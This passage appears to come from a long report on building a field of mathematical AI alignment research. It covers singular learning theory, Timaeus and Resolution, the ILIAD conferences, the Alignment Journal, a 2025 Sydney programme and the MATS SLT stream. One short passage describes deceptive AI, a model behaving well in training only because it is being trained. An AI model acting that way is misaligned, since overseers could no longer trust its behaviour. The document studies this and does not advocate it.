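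Murfet thinks the first of these is closer to the truth. He argued that deep learning has succeeded with essentially no theory because large learning machines tend to work, and that this doesn't mean alignment will be just as easy. Filan wasn't sure this was why others were optimistic. He suggested that many of them think the key to alignment is already in the data and developers only have to find a way to use it. If they are right, alignment may not need much theory either, and Murfet agreed that he would have to reconsider if experiments began to solve alignment while capabilities stalled. For now, he preferred to try to develop the theory. He said it would be extremely embarrassing to face disaster and then learn that a fairly small number of people could have prevented it by thinking hard for a few years.

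I find the part of this argument about capabilities fairly persuasive as long as progress continues without theory, but it depends on the state of the field and has to be checked again as the field changes.

Recruiting scientists carries a separate risk, because a physicist who learns about neural networks in order to work on safety can later use the knowledge for something else. Timaeus replied that scientists were already starting to think about AI on their own as its risks became more visible, and that the open questions were when they would begin to contribute and what they would work on. If the scientists would have come anyway, outreach does less harm but also deserves less credit for bringing them. It might still influence which problems they choose. A free week on alignment at Wytham Abbey could plausibly do that, while a workshop on singularities with no mention of safety probably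 does it less well.

Timaeus promised in 2023 to set up institutional arrangements to deal with these risks. Resolution has since said that it will publish openly and quickly by default, subject to a review for dual use (research that could be used for harm as well as good). That rule is sensible for papers, but it covers less of the risk than it would have in 2023, because Resolution also plans to automate much of its research and hopes to collect data from human experts to teach AI models to judge which research questions are worth pursuing. Companies trying to build more powerful AI would also like models with that skill.

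## The ILIAD conferences, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 meetings were about singular learning theory (SLT) and its uses. In 2024, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and others started ILIAD, a conference that covered SLT and several other mathematical approaches to alignment. The organizers have announced an edition every summer: ILIAD in 2024, ODYSSEY in 2025 and AENEID in 2026, names that appear not to be acronyms.

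### Three summers at Lighthaven

The organizers chose Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, for all three editions and charged nothing for tickets. *Announcing ILIAD* (2024) called the first a five-day conference but gave its dates as 28 August to 3 September, which is seven days. The organizers planned for more than 100 people. About 120 came (Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, *Proceedings of ILIAD*, 2025). Participants could ask for help with travel and lodging, and Lighthaven had shared rooms for about 60 per cent of them. So the main obstacle to attending was selection rather than money, and the organizers told one disappointed applicant that they had many more applications than places.

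The announcement named 11 speakers. Hoogland came from Timaeus, which helped organize the conference, and Murfet from the University of Melbourne. James Crutchfield, Paul Riechers and Adam Shai worked on computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that Crutchfield, a physicist, had pioneered. Scott Garrabrant, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy had been working on alignment theory for years. The other three were Tom Everitt, Fernando Rosas and Lucius Bushnaq.

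ODYSSEY ran from 25 to 29 August 2025. *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025) again advertised more than 100 attendees, and the conference's home page gave the same figure afterwards. It listed 14 confirmed attendees, including Murfet and Hoogland again, Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. *Announcing ILIAD 2026* gave AENEID's dates as 3 to 7 August 2026 and raised the planned attendance to between 150 and 200, but named no speakers.

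By then an organization, also named Iliad, ran the conference. Gietelink Oldenziel calls it an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment, and it also runs courses and a fellowship. Its parent is Principles of Intelligence, the nonprofit that runs the PIBBSS fellowship.

### How the scope widened

All three editions were unconferences, in which participants set much of the programme. In 2024 the organizers also set up five tracks of organized sessions, each with a leader, for people who preferred not to direct their own learning. Participants could follow as many of the tracks as they liked, or none. The ODYSSEY organizers planned to add a more conventional element by inviting people with provisionally accepted papers to give featured talks. Both later announcements refer applicants to the 2024 schedule for a sense of what to expect.

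Hoogland led the SLT track. Riechers led the track on computational mechanics, which studies the structure that a good predictor needs. Suppose hidden states generate a sequence of symbols. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a model has to track how probable each state is, given the symbols it has seen so far. Researchers at Simplex, where Riechers and Shai work, look for these probabilities inside trained transformers.

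Two tracks had less to do with neural networks. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann led the one on agent foundations, which uses decision theory, logic, game theory and economics to study what it means to reason, believe and want. Everitt led the one on causal incentives, which uses diagrams of cause and effect to find out what an AI system has an incentive to influence. Wentworth led the fifth track, "How It All Fits Together", on the field's history and direction.

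In 2025 the organizers added debate and scalable oversight to their list of topics, and they kept the same list in 2026. Debate is a method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, in the hope that judging the argument is easier than finding the answer.

### What SLT gained and lost

The conferences brought SLT better critics. Kosoy and Garrabrant were listed as speakers alongside Murfet in 2024, though he had once thought their research was too far from statistics for SLT to be useful to them. Kosoy also wrote the review that questioned the focus on phase transitions, and the week-long conference was a good opportunity to debate that in person.

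It also gained a neighbour, Simplex, with a complementary theory. Gietelink Oldenziel describes the Timaeus and Simplex agendas as fundamental science based on a mathematical framework "handed down from a bearded ur-figure", Watanabe for Timaeus and Crutchfield for Simplex. Computational mechanics starts from the data and derives what an ideal predictor must represent. SLT starts from a class of models and describes which of their solutions a learner will prefer with a given number of examples. A researcher could use both to get from training data to internal structure.

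A year after debate and scalable oversight became topics at ODYSSEY, Timaeus's researchers joined Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on debate for years, to form Resolution. The conference may have had little to do with this, because Timaeus was already working with Irving's institute before ODYSSEY.

SLT got less attention at ILIAD than at the 2023 summit, which had spent most of two weeks on it. It was one of five tracks, and Murfet and Hoogland were two of the 11 speakers in 2024 and two of the 14 confirmed attendees in 2025. A geometer who knew nothing about neural networks could learn about more kinds of alignment research at ILIAD, but would probably learn less SLT.

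A broader conference also doesn't provide the critics who would be most useful to SLT. The main uncertainties about SLT are whether results about Bayesian learners carry over to SGD, and whether estimates that work in small models are meaningful in very large ones. Experimentalists who train large models could help settle both. ILIAD advertises for people interested in mathematical approaches to alignment, who may not object when a theory is remote from practice.

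### The proceedings

Gietelink Oldenziel and Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, started a proceedings because they thought there was no good place to publish abstract work on alignment. In their view, machine-learning conferences lean towards near-term problems that experiments can address, while theorists post on internet forums or talk privately. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel also report that some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy, overconfident and ignorant of earlier work, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow, incremental and too fond of credentials. The pair find a good deal of truth in both sets of complaints.

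The first issue contained nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference. It took more than eight months, which its editors called silly. They asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, chosen at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. They also found it hard to keep a consistent standard, though they thought the overall quality was good.

The editors changed the process for ODYSSEY. Submissions were due in June 2025 and went through OpenReview, a peer-review website, where anyone could read them. In April, two months before the deadline, the editors put the size of the proceedings at about 25 submissions, which must have been an estimate. They also offered to pay reviewers. *An Alignment Journal: Features and policies* (Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates as $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. With about two and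 a half reviews per paper, the cost came to about $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies. It is hard to tell what effect the money had, because the editors had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers when they wrote this account, and the conference deadline may have been what made people prompt.

One reviewer of each accepted paper received another $100 to write a second abstract to go beside the authors' own. These reviewers were instructed to describe specific deficiencies instead of giving a verdict, so that readers could judge the paper for themselves. The editors had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording, but there was very little conflict.

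Riedel and colleagues later published three of these abstracts as examples. None of the three papers is about SLT, but the editors chose them to show what a reviewer abstract can do, so the three are weak evidence of how much SLT the proceedings contain.

Aryeh Brill's "A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence" is the closest in subject. Brill imagines a predictor with a fixed capacity that faces many tasks, a few common and most rare. It can divide its capacity between small, specialized circuits that each help with one task and larger, general circuits that help with all of them. Brill works out that small predictors should use only specialized circuits. Above a threshold size, the best predictor suddenly devotes a large share of its capacity to general ones, and its loss then falls faster as capacity grows.

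Part of this result is intuitive, because as a predictor gets bigger, the tasks it hasn't covered become rarer, so another specialized circuit helps less and a general one eventually becomes the better addition. That doesn't explain why so many general circuits should appear at once, and the reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, complained that the paper doesn't explain it either. Saurous also pointed out that nothing in the model learns. The result resembles a phase transition in SLT, in that the best solution changes abruptly as a quantity grows. But here the quantity is the predictor's size, whereas in SLT it is the number of examples, so the result is no reason to expect a sudden change during training.

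In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) ask when a very wide, untrained network with random weights behaves like a random function, so that its outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. Given suitable settings, this happens exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average over a standard Gaussian variable is zero. The activation function is the function each neuron applies to its input.

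A short calculation shows why the average matters. Suppose that two inputs to the network produce values with correlation ρ at one layer. In a very wide network whose values have a variance of 1 at each layer, their correlation at the next layer is

E[σ(u)σ(v)] / E[σ(u)²]

where u and v are standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, u and v are independent, and the top of the fraction is the square of the average of σ. The correlation therefore stays at zero only if that average is zero. The popular activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has an average of about 0.4. Two uncorrelated inputs come out of one such layer with a correlation of about 0.32. Subtracting the average from ReLU solves the problem. The function tanh is symmetric around zero and needs no correction.

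Dunbar and Aaronson wanted such networks to study a conjecture by ARC about the limits of interpretability. The conjecture is roughly that if a network has a property that would be an extremely unlikely coincidence in a random network, there is a short explanation for it. Their candidate property is that no input makes all the outputs negative. This counts as a coincidence only if random networks behave like random functions, which is why they needed the theorem. The anonymous reviewer called the theorem a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results.

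Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, is the kind of established scientist the organizers of these meetings hope to attract. ODYSSEY provided a venue for the paper, but it did not bring him into the field. He had already worked on AI safety at OpenAI, and a grant for research on complexity theory and alignment supported the paper.

The third example, Abram Demski's "Communication & Trust", belongs to agent foundations. It examines when an agent that follows a particular decision theory would have no reason to rewrite itself. Herrmann, who had led the agent foundations track the year before, warned in a review that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. *Research Reflections*, an essay that seems to be Demski's own account, says that the paper "leaves much to be desired",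 but that writing it unexpectedly brought several ideas together and made a colleague's mathematics feel urgent rather than just interesting. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a deadline and a sympathetic audience can lead to new research as well as help publish it.

### The Alignment Journal

The proceedings were partly a trial run for a journal. Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, first announced the journal in early 2026, in an announcement titled *An Alignment Journal*. It is a sister project of the conferences. Iliad helps run it, Principles of Intelligence sponsors it, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for its first year.

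Riedel and MacKinlay kept the reviewer abstracts and proposed to raise the pay to between $500 and $2,000 a review. They intended to match reviewers to papers much more carefully. Unlike the proceedings, the journal is archival, so authors cannot publish the same paper in another journal or at a conference. They had said submissions might open in April at the earliest, but according to the September 2026 update *The Alignment Journal*, the editors were only then starting to invite selected authors. They planned to let everyone submit in October.

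The people who have agreed to help are the journal's best asset so far. The senior editors include Murfet, Kosoy and Andrew Saxe of University College London, a deep learning theorist with a reputation outside the safety community who worked out exact solutions for how deep linear networks learn. The advisory board includes Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and now works on AI safety at OpenAI. Advisers don't handle papers, so joining the board is weaker evidence of commitment than becoming an editor.

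One reader thought the journal's first announcement addressed the alignment community instead of academics, and quoted phrases such as "credibly status-accruing" and "counterfactually positive impact". The editors replied that this was just how they talked and promised to be more conventional. Another reader pointed out that much of the work in the journal's scope is not about alignment in the strict sense of matching an AI's values to human ones.

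The journal's scope could be a poor fit for some SLT work. The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared, and will reject without review any interpretability paper that reports findings about a model but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. A theorem about learning coefficients would fit easily, but a paper that divides the training of one small transformer into stages might not fit unless it also made a more general argument. Such papers can still be submitted to machine-learning conferences.

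The lack of replications is a more serious gap. Small groups with close ties to one another produced much of the evidence for SLT in neural networks, so independent attempts to repeat their experiments would be especially valuable. When a reader asked about replications, the editors said they did not yet plan to publish them, and one argued that they matter less in machine learning than in the physical sciences. The journal does welcome refutations of published results under its September rules, so it may publish a replication that contradicts an SLT result, but probably not one that confirms it.

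## The 2025 Sydney programme for mathematicians

In 2025 Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson, a representation theorist at the University of Sydney, ran a six-week focus period at the university's mathematical research institute, from 3 November to 12 December. It was longer and closer to academic mathematics than ILIAD, which brings together people already interested in alignment theory for a few days at a time. They wrote in the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* that many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point into the subject". They hoped to set out some guiding questions, in consultation with experts at the forefront of AI development.

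The complaint dates back to at least 2022, when a self-described "hopelessly pure" mathematician asked online, in *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*, which problems might appeal to somebody like them. They hadn't found any yet, and couldn't tell whether there were none or they just hadn't come across them.

### Thirty sessions in six weeks

The institute lists 30 sessions, counting a two-part lecture by Marcus Hutter as one.

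| Subject | Sessions | Speakers or topics |
|---|---|---|
| Agent theory | 11 | Vanessa Kosoy (7), Cole Wyeth (2), Marcus Hutter, and a question session with Hutter and Wyeth |
| Singular learning theory (SLT) | 8 | Simon Pepin Lehalleur (2), Andy Gordon (2), Edmund Lau, Will Troiani, Chris Elliott, Ronan Hitchcock |
| Interpretability | 1 | Chris Olah |
| Optimization | 1 | Peter Bartlett |
| Cryptography | 1 | Shafi Goldwasser |
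| Other | 8 | Introduction, lectures by Vinayak Pathak, in-context regression, Bayesian views of transformers, psychometrics, alignment agendas, policy, and a question session with Lau |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, Gordon's sessions were about susceptibilities, which generalize the local learning coefficient (LLC) but are also a tool for interpretability. The list is probably incomplete, since it has a third lecture by Wyeth but no second.

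Agent theory, the largest group, is about what an ideal reasoner would believe and do. Hutter presented AIXI, his definition of an optimal agent in an unknown environment. Wyeth lectured on Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, which uses every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Troiani's talk continued the work that he and Murfet had discussed at Wytham Abbey in 2023. He embeds Turing machines in linear logic to study what happens when a program's code changes by an infinitesimal amount.

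The programme ran in an odd order for newcomers. Murfet gave an introduction on 4 November, but the talk on the basics of SLT came on 9 December, three days before the end and after most of the other SLT talks. A session on making sense of the different alignment agendas came on 8 December. On the last day, Kosoy explained why she thinks alignment needs mathematical rigour and how her six earlier sessions fit together. The order would matter less to visitors who came for a week or to people who already knew the field, as most of the SLT speakers did. The institute names only the speakers, so it is hard to tell how many newcomers attended.

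The programme did better on guiding questions. For example, Hitchcock gave a talk about the sampling method that researchers use to estimate the LLC, which theorists are surprised to find seems to work in very large networks. He asked which neighbourhood of a trained solution the sampler explores and how long it takes to leave. Probabilists have studied such exit times for decades, so they could start on this problem without first learning much about AI. Hitchcock derived formulas for two special classes of loss function, set out some subproblems, and tried to state more precisely the question of whether training is Bayesian learning. Pepin Lehalleur raised the open question of how the structure of the data-generating process shows up in the geometry of the loss.

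The institute posted the abstracts and links to a few recordings but no list of problems, so a mathematician who wasn't in Sydney would have to search the abstracts for these questions.

### How many bits a model needs

On 11 November, Lau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), took questions about safety research, including AISI's call for work on learning theory. His talk on 20 November was about minimum description length, the idea that the best model of some data is the one that compresses it most.

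A two-part code sends the model first and then the data, encoded using the model. The sender has to round the model's weights, because writing down an exact real number could take infinitely many digits. Coarser rounding shortens the first part of the message but makes the model worse, so the code for each example in the second part gets slightly longer. With n examples, the best compromise is to accept an excess loss of about 1/n per example, which adds only a bounded amount to the whole message.

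Lau's code gives shorter names to models that occupy more of the space of possible weights. If the weight settings within the tolerance fill a fraction V of the space, the name has length log(1/V). At a tolerance of 1/n, this length equals the complexity penalty in Watanabe's free energy formula up to a bounded remainder, so the learning coefficient λ determines the length of the name. In the earlier two-parameter examples, with 10,000 data points, the name is about 14 bits long for the disc and about 4 for the cross.

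The theorem assumes that the model can represent the source of the data exactly. A week later, Kosoy gave a talk on what to do without that assumption, which she thinks almost every real-world phenomenon violates. Her approach replaces single probabilities with sets of them. The two talks would have given a newcomer a fair idea of what SLT assumes.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity*, the preprint behind the talk, also connects the theorem to quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. For a model with d weights and a tolerated loss increase of ε, it estimates that each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. This argument is less formal, because it compares the volume of a rounding cell with the volume of the region of good settings, and a cell may not fit inside a region of equal volume, just as a square doesn't fit inside a long, thin strip of the same area. Uniform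 rounding could therefore need more bits than the estimate gives.

Lau and his four co-authors, all at Timaeus, tested the idea on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, and repeated this at many points in training. Models with higher estimated LLCs were harder to compress. Over a large part of training the relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), though the fits exclude some points.

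This is useful because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, and compression offers a check on the estimates that doesn't depend on the sampler. It is only a rough test of the formula. The preprint describes the straight line in one place as a relationship with the number of rounding levels and in another, as the formula predicts, with the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels. Lau and his co-authors also caution that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and are probably some way from the true values.

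### Why unstable steps can help

Bartlett, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke on 10 December about gradient descent with steps so large that the loss goes up and down. In classical theory, steps should be small enough to avoid this. Suppose the loss is βw²/2, a bowl with curvature β. A step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηβ. If η is less than 2/β, w moves towards the bottom of the bowl. If η is more than 2/β, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and w diverges.

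In neural networks, unlike this bowl, the curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η. It then hovers there, while the loss jumps around but falls in the long run. Researchers call this the edge of stability. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) explains how large steps can help in a much simpler case, a linear classifier that can separate two classes of examples perfectly.

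The loss of such a classifier has no minimum. It approaches zero as the weights grow in a direction that separates the classes, and the landscape flattens along the way. A step that is too big for the steep part can therefore be safe later. Wu and colleagues prove that once the loss is below 1/η, it falls at every step.

It remains to show that the early, erratic steps don't move the weights in the wrong direction. Suppose the examples have length at most 1 and a flat boundary separates the classes with a margin of γ. Every example then pulls the weights towards the separating direction, so each step, however large, moves them at least γ times its own length in that direction. This is true even if the loss goes up for a while.

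If η is at least the number of examples, the length of the erratic phase is roughly proportional to η. After t more steps the loss is about 1/(ηt), ignoring logarithmic factors. A run of T steps can therefore use an η proportional to T, chosen so that the erratic phase takes up to half the steps, and end with a loss of about 1/T². Wu and colleagues also construct a dataset on which gradient descent cannot get the loss below about 1/T in T steps if the loss never rises.

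The constants are so large that, with 1,000 examples and a margin of 0.1, the 1/T² guarantee only begins at 12 million steps. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on the number of examples can be improved. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) proves a substantially faster rate for the same kind of classifier.

These results are mostly about speed. When the step size grows with the budget, Wu and colleagues can't prove that the final classifier has a good margin, so they rely on standard theory to show that it generalizes. The talk was still relevant to a programme with so much SLT in it, because a Bayesian posterior has no step size, and anybody who wants to apply results about the posterior to real training will have to deal with effects that depend on step size.

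### Three well-known visitors

Bartlett is one of the best-known learning theorists, Goldwasser shared a Turing Award for her work in cryptography, and Olah co-founded Anthropic and leads its interpretability team. The organizers attracted all three to a programme with "AI safety" in its title, and a sceptical mathematician in Sydney might reasonably have taken the subject more seriously as a result.

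The three talks are poor evidence that the wider machine-learning community accepts SLT, because none of them was about SLT, going by their abstracts. Bartlett's abstract doesn't mention safety either, and he spoke in a special seminar of the institute. Goldwasser spoke on the same day in the Dean's Lecture Series. She discussed how interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier checks the claims of a powerful prover, can help people trust machine learning, including the output of language models. Her subject is closer to safety, and the inventors of debate drew on the same theory, but she has worked on such proofs since long before anybody applied SLT to alignment.

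Olah's case differs because he was already a safety researcher. His visit is a sign of good relations between SLT researchers and an AI laboratory, and he was the kind of expert the organizers had promised to consult.

### Levine's invitation

The Sydney programme had no list of problems. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, provided one the following September. He had been talking to colleagues about AI safety for several years. In *Math (education) for AI safety*, Levine (2023) asked how to prepare maths students for the moral questions they would face as AI engineers, and in October 2024 he spoke about research directions at the Newton Institute in Cambridge. Others had started collecting problems too. In *contributing to an open problems list*, Kumar (2025) asked researchers for problems to present at ODYSSEY, the second ILIAD conference.

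In "Math for AI Safety: An Invitation for Mathematicians", Levine arranges the subject by mathematical field, so that logicians, probabilists, algebraists and geometers can each turn to their own section. He appeals to what he calls the civic mathematician, who chooses problems for the good they might do. The paper contains eight open problems, most with a small first case, which he considers accessible to a mathematician with no experience of AI safety. An online repository has many more.

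One problem simplifies the case of the agent that learned to move right instead of fetching the coin. A small network learns to play on a line, and the coin is somewhere other than the right-hand end in a fraction ε of the training episodes. The problem is to find how likely the network is to learn "move right". Levine notes that for linear policies the answer depends on how the input is encoded and not on the random starting weights. For networks of finite width, the answer is not known for any ε, even with only two neurons.

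Two of the problems test SLT directly. One is whether some version of the learning coefficient rises in steps as the loss of a deep linear network falls in steps. The first difficulty is that the LLC is defined at a minimum, but between steps the network sits near a saddle, where some directions lead further down. The other problem is about networks that add numbers modulo p, which can use a method based on waves of different frequencies that a researcher can read off the weights. Levine asks whether the solutions with the lowest LLC must all have this form, starting with p = 5 and nine neurons. If they must, simplicity in the sense of SLT would at least sometimes imply that humans can understand the result. A counterexample would show that simplicity in this sense doesn't guarantee a form that researchers know how to read.

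AI models wrote much of this material. According to Levine, Anthropic's Claude Fable produced about 200 pages of open problems one night in July 2026 while he slept. He then had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check whether the problems were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. Those that passed went into the repository. The check also revealed a gap in a published theorem by Andrew Critch on how programs that read each other's source code can prove that they will cooperate. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and other researchers have since verified a version of the theorem by computer.

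That is good evidence that the models can check mathematics. Relevance to AI safety is much harder to check, because it can't be proved. A problem can be open and well posed even if solving it wouldn't make any AI system safer.

### The dispute over recruitment

The same month, an academic mathematician published *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* on the forum LessWrong. They described colleagues who watched AI prove career-defining theorems and wondered whether their own work still mattered. They also said that senior researchers were leaving for AI laboratories, some without having thought about existential risk for five minutes. When asked for sources, they cited almost only conversations with other mathematicians, so the account reflects only part of the profession.

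One commenter wanted somebody to explain the state of alignment in terms mathematicians could understand. They recalled that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organizations, had tried in the early 2010s to break alignment into problems that would appeal to mathematicians, before mostly giving up on finishing its technical agenda in time. A participant asked whether such problems had ever attracted anybody who would otherwise have stayed away, or had led to useful work. Nobody offered an example. Levine announced his repository in the same discussion, but it was too new to show either.

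Others thought the important problems don't come in this form. One commenter argued that many are either too hard or ill-defined. Programs are so varied that it is hard to prove anything general about them, and mathematicians make progress only where there is enough structure. Decision theory is ill-defined because it seems to need an account of what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. No such situation exists, so somebody first has to work out philosophically what a good account would look like. The commenter said progress is still possible, but the problems have to become tractable without losing their relevance to AI. A working mathematician agreed.

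A more pessimistic commenter doubted that anyone can direct newcomers to the parts of alignment that matter. They thought that even three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would not come close to a solution, and suggested working on ways to increase human intelligence instead.

Kosoy's talk at the Sydney programme was about Newcomb's paradox, in which an agent must choose while knowing that somebody has predicted its choice. She tried to turn this philosophical confusion into mathematics, and claimed that doing so dissolves the confusion or at least reduces it. The SLT questions are better defined, but the link between their answers and safety is less certain. Posing precise problems seems worthwhile where the definitions already exist, as with Levine's coin, but it would be a mistake to assume that the resulting list covers the whole problem.

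The post instead prioritised persuading a substantial fraction of mathematicians not to join AI laboratories, which it described as much easier than recruiting them to alignment, a stretch goal. Its author reported having persuaded about 20 people they knew, through conversations, that the chance of catastrophe was above 5 per cent, but worried that this worked only because those people already trusted them. One reply argued that people find it harder to think about what not to do than about what to do, and harder to admit that a problem is real if they have no way of working on it. If so, even modest research problems could help with persuasion.

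Persuasion has the advantage of not depending on anybody solving alignment. Its effect depends on how easily the laboratories can hire somebody else and on what the mathematician would have done there, since some, like Jacob Tsimerman, go to work on safety. Levine combines the two approaches, recruiting researchers while also suggesting that not building superintelligence may be the safest path for now.

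Another mathematician, Xiaoyu He, argues that mathematicians have unusual leverage because they supply the AI laboratories with talent and because many unsolved safety problems are mathematical. He also observes that mathematicians cope with heavy subjects by concentrating on "enticing little puzzles". People who compile lists of safety problems for mathematicians risk doing the same. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay responding to He, discusses only what AI will do to mathematics and does not address his argument about safety.

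### Where recruits can go

Murfet co-founded Resolution about six months after the Sydney programme ended, and in July 2026 Resolution invited theorists to apply. By September its learning theory team had stopped taking applications because it had too many, according to a mathematical physicist in the LessWrong discussion who was leaving a postdoctoral post for AI safety. This is one applicant's account, but it suggests that the diagnosis from Sydney is already out of date in one respect, because some mathematicians have found where to apply and there aren't enough people in the field to take them on.

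Resolution has since added a team for agent foundations, the subject of many of the problems that commenters had called ill-defined. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says the team will soon recruit more experienced researchers and later take on interns and junior researchers, whom Resolution had not planned to develop when it launched. Gillen also thinks the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally ranks efforts to delay superintelligence above technical research.

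Mathematicians who only want to learn the subject can do so more easily. The Fields Institute in Toronto, another mathematical research institute, now hosts lectures on the subject. Liokumovich (2026) gave the fifth, *Mathematics for AI Safety*, on 28 September.

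## The singular learning theory stream at MATS

Mathematicians can learn about AI safety from lectures like those in Sydney and Toronto, but they usually need a supervisor for their first research project. Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland began supervising projects on singular learning theory (SLT) at MATS in January 2024, about a year after Hoogland was a fellow there. MATS originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

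### How the fellowship works

MATS has grown quickly. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 98 fellows worked with 57 mentors that summer, and 115 people had applied to be mentors. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. MATS moved to three cohorts a year when its first autumn cohort began in September 2026.

Applicants choose one or more broad tracks, such as empirical research or theory, and then apply to streams within them. For winter 2027, MATS gives all applicants a 20-minute reasoning test and also assesses empirical-track applicants on research taste and coding. Mentors then review the applications to their own streams, often with interviews and work tests. Final offers depend on how mentors and applicants rank each other.

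The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley, with a smaller group in London. For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 in the autumn, and pays for housing, meals and travel. Fellows on technical tracks also get up to $16,000 a month for computing. They share an office, so they can usually ask somebody nearby when they get stuck.

Mentors meet their fellows for at least an hour a week. MATS also employs research managers, who check in with most fellows every week, ask what is holding up the project, and help the mentor keep track of it. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 estimated that they got 10 per cent more done than they would have without research management.

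Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In January 2026, MATS said that about 75 per cent of fellows continue, and that the extension makes up about 60 per cent of the time fellows spend in the programme. The extension matters for SLT because ten weeks is a short time to learn the theory, learn to run experiments and then find something new.

### Hoogland's path from fellow to mentor

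Hoogland joined the winter 2022–23 cohort, which had 58 fellows and 17 mentors. The cohort spent six weeks online and two months in Berkeley. Evan Hubinger supervised him in a stream on deceptive AI. A deceptive model might behave well in training only because it is in training, so its good behaviour would reveal little about its aims. One response is to study how those aims form.

During the MATS fellowship, Jesse Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop as they train, according to MATS's alumni profile *Jesse Hoogland*. This led him to help organize the 2023 summit in Berkeley and the Oxford conference that autumn. He calls MATS "the inflection point" that set him up to become a technical safety researcher.

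The order of events supports the profile's account, since the summit opened only a few months after Hoogland's cohort, but the profile is advertising, and MATS features its most successful alumni. Murfet had come to alignment without any programme, so Hoogland is the better example of a fellowship changing what somebody works on.

MATS also lists Simplex, the computational mechanics group, among the organizations its alumni founded, so Simplex and Timaeus have roots in the same fellowship.

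Hoogland returned as a mentor in the winter of 2023–24, alongside Murfet. MATS received 429 applications that winter and accepted 63 people, or 15 per cent. Acceptance rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6 to 33 per cent.

### Ten hours on a small open problem

The stream's earlier call for applicants is undated but was probably for that winter. Murfet and Hoogland were new mentors then, and the call mentions a ten-hour task set by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who used such a task that winter.

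Hoogland and Murfet set applicants a task similar to Nanda's. Applicants spent ten hours, or at most 16, on a small open problem in developmental interpretability and wrote up their progress. They could start from example notebooks and copy as much as they liked. They did not have to solve the problem, or even make much progress. Those who had already done Nanda's task could submit that instead if it was relevant.

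The two mentors listed algebraic geometry, statistical physics, dynamical systems and developmental biology among the natural backgrounds for the work, but required none of them. They gave priority to people with software development experience who knew PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, and could get experiments running quickly on their own.

This fits what Timaeus needed at the time, because it had few people to train models. Mentoring was also remote. Fellows met Murfet in a weekly group and talked online more often with Hoogland and their collaborators, so anyone who could not fix their own code would have lost a lot of time.

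### MATS cuts back on interpretability

That winter, 52 per cent of the fellows' final presentations were about interpretability of some kind, and 37 per cent were about mechanistic interpretability. MATS thought mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and decided to reduce its share in the next cohort. It planned to take on more work on evaluations, scalable oversight and control (research on how to use AI systems safely even if they try to misbehave).

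MATS thinks of its mentors as a portfolio of bets. Another mentor adds less in a crowded area than in a neglected one, and some research may turn out to be useful only in combination with other research. MATS was also large enough to change the makeup of the field. It had about 60 fellows when it estimated that there were about 500 technical safety researchers. In summer 2024, MATS supported about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, including at least four mentors in governance. The program still included some interpretability research.

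It isn't obvious what this reasoning implies for SLT. The stream was about a kind of interpretability, but very few other people could supervise it, which makes the stream a more valuable bet than another mechanistic interpretability stream. MATS advertised the SLT stream again in 2025.

### New tools, new projects

The later call, a MATS page titled *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, dates from 2025. In it Murfet describes leaving academia early that year, and the page was online by December. It doesn't mention phase transitions, the central idea of the earlier call. The mentors instead offer projects on how models acquire structure, how to find the structures responsible for generalization, how to make a model forget something, and how to elicit harmful outputs by changing the data.

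Fellows would use three main tools: the local learning coefficient (LLC); susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to a change in the data; and Bayesian influence functions, which measure how the model's predictions respond.

The idea behind an influence function is fairly simple. Suppose that the posterior gives each setting of the weights, w, a probability proportional to

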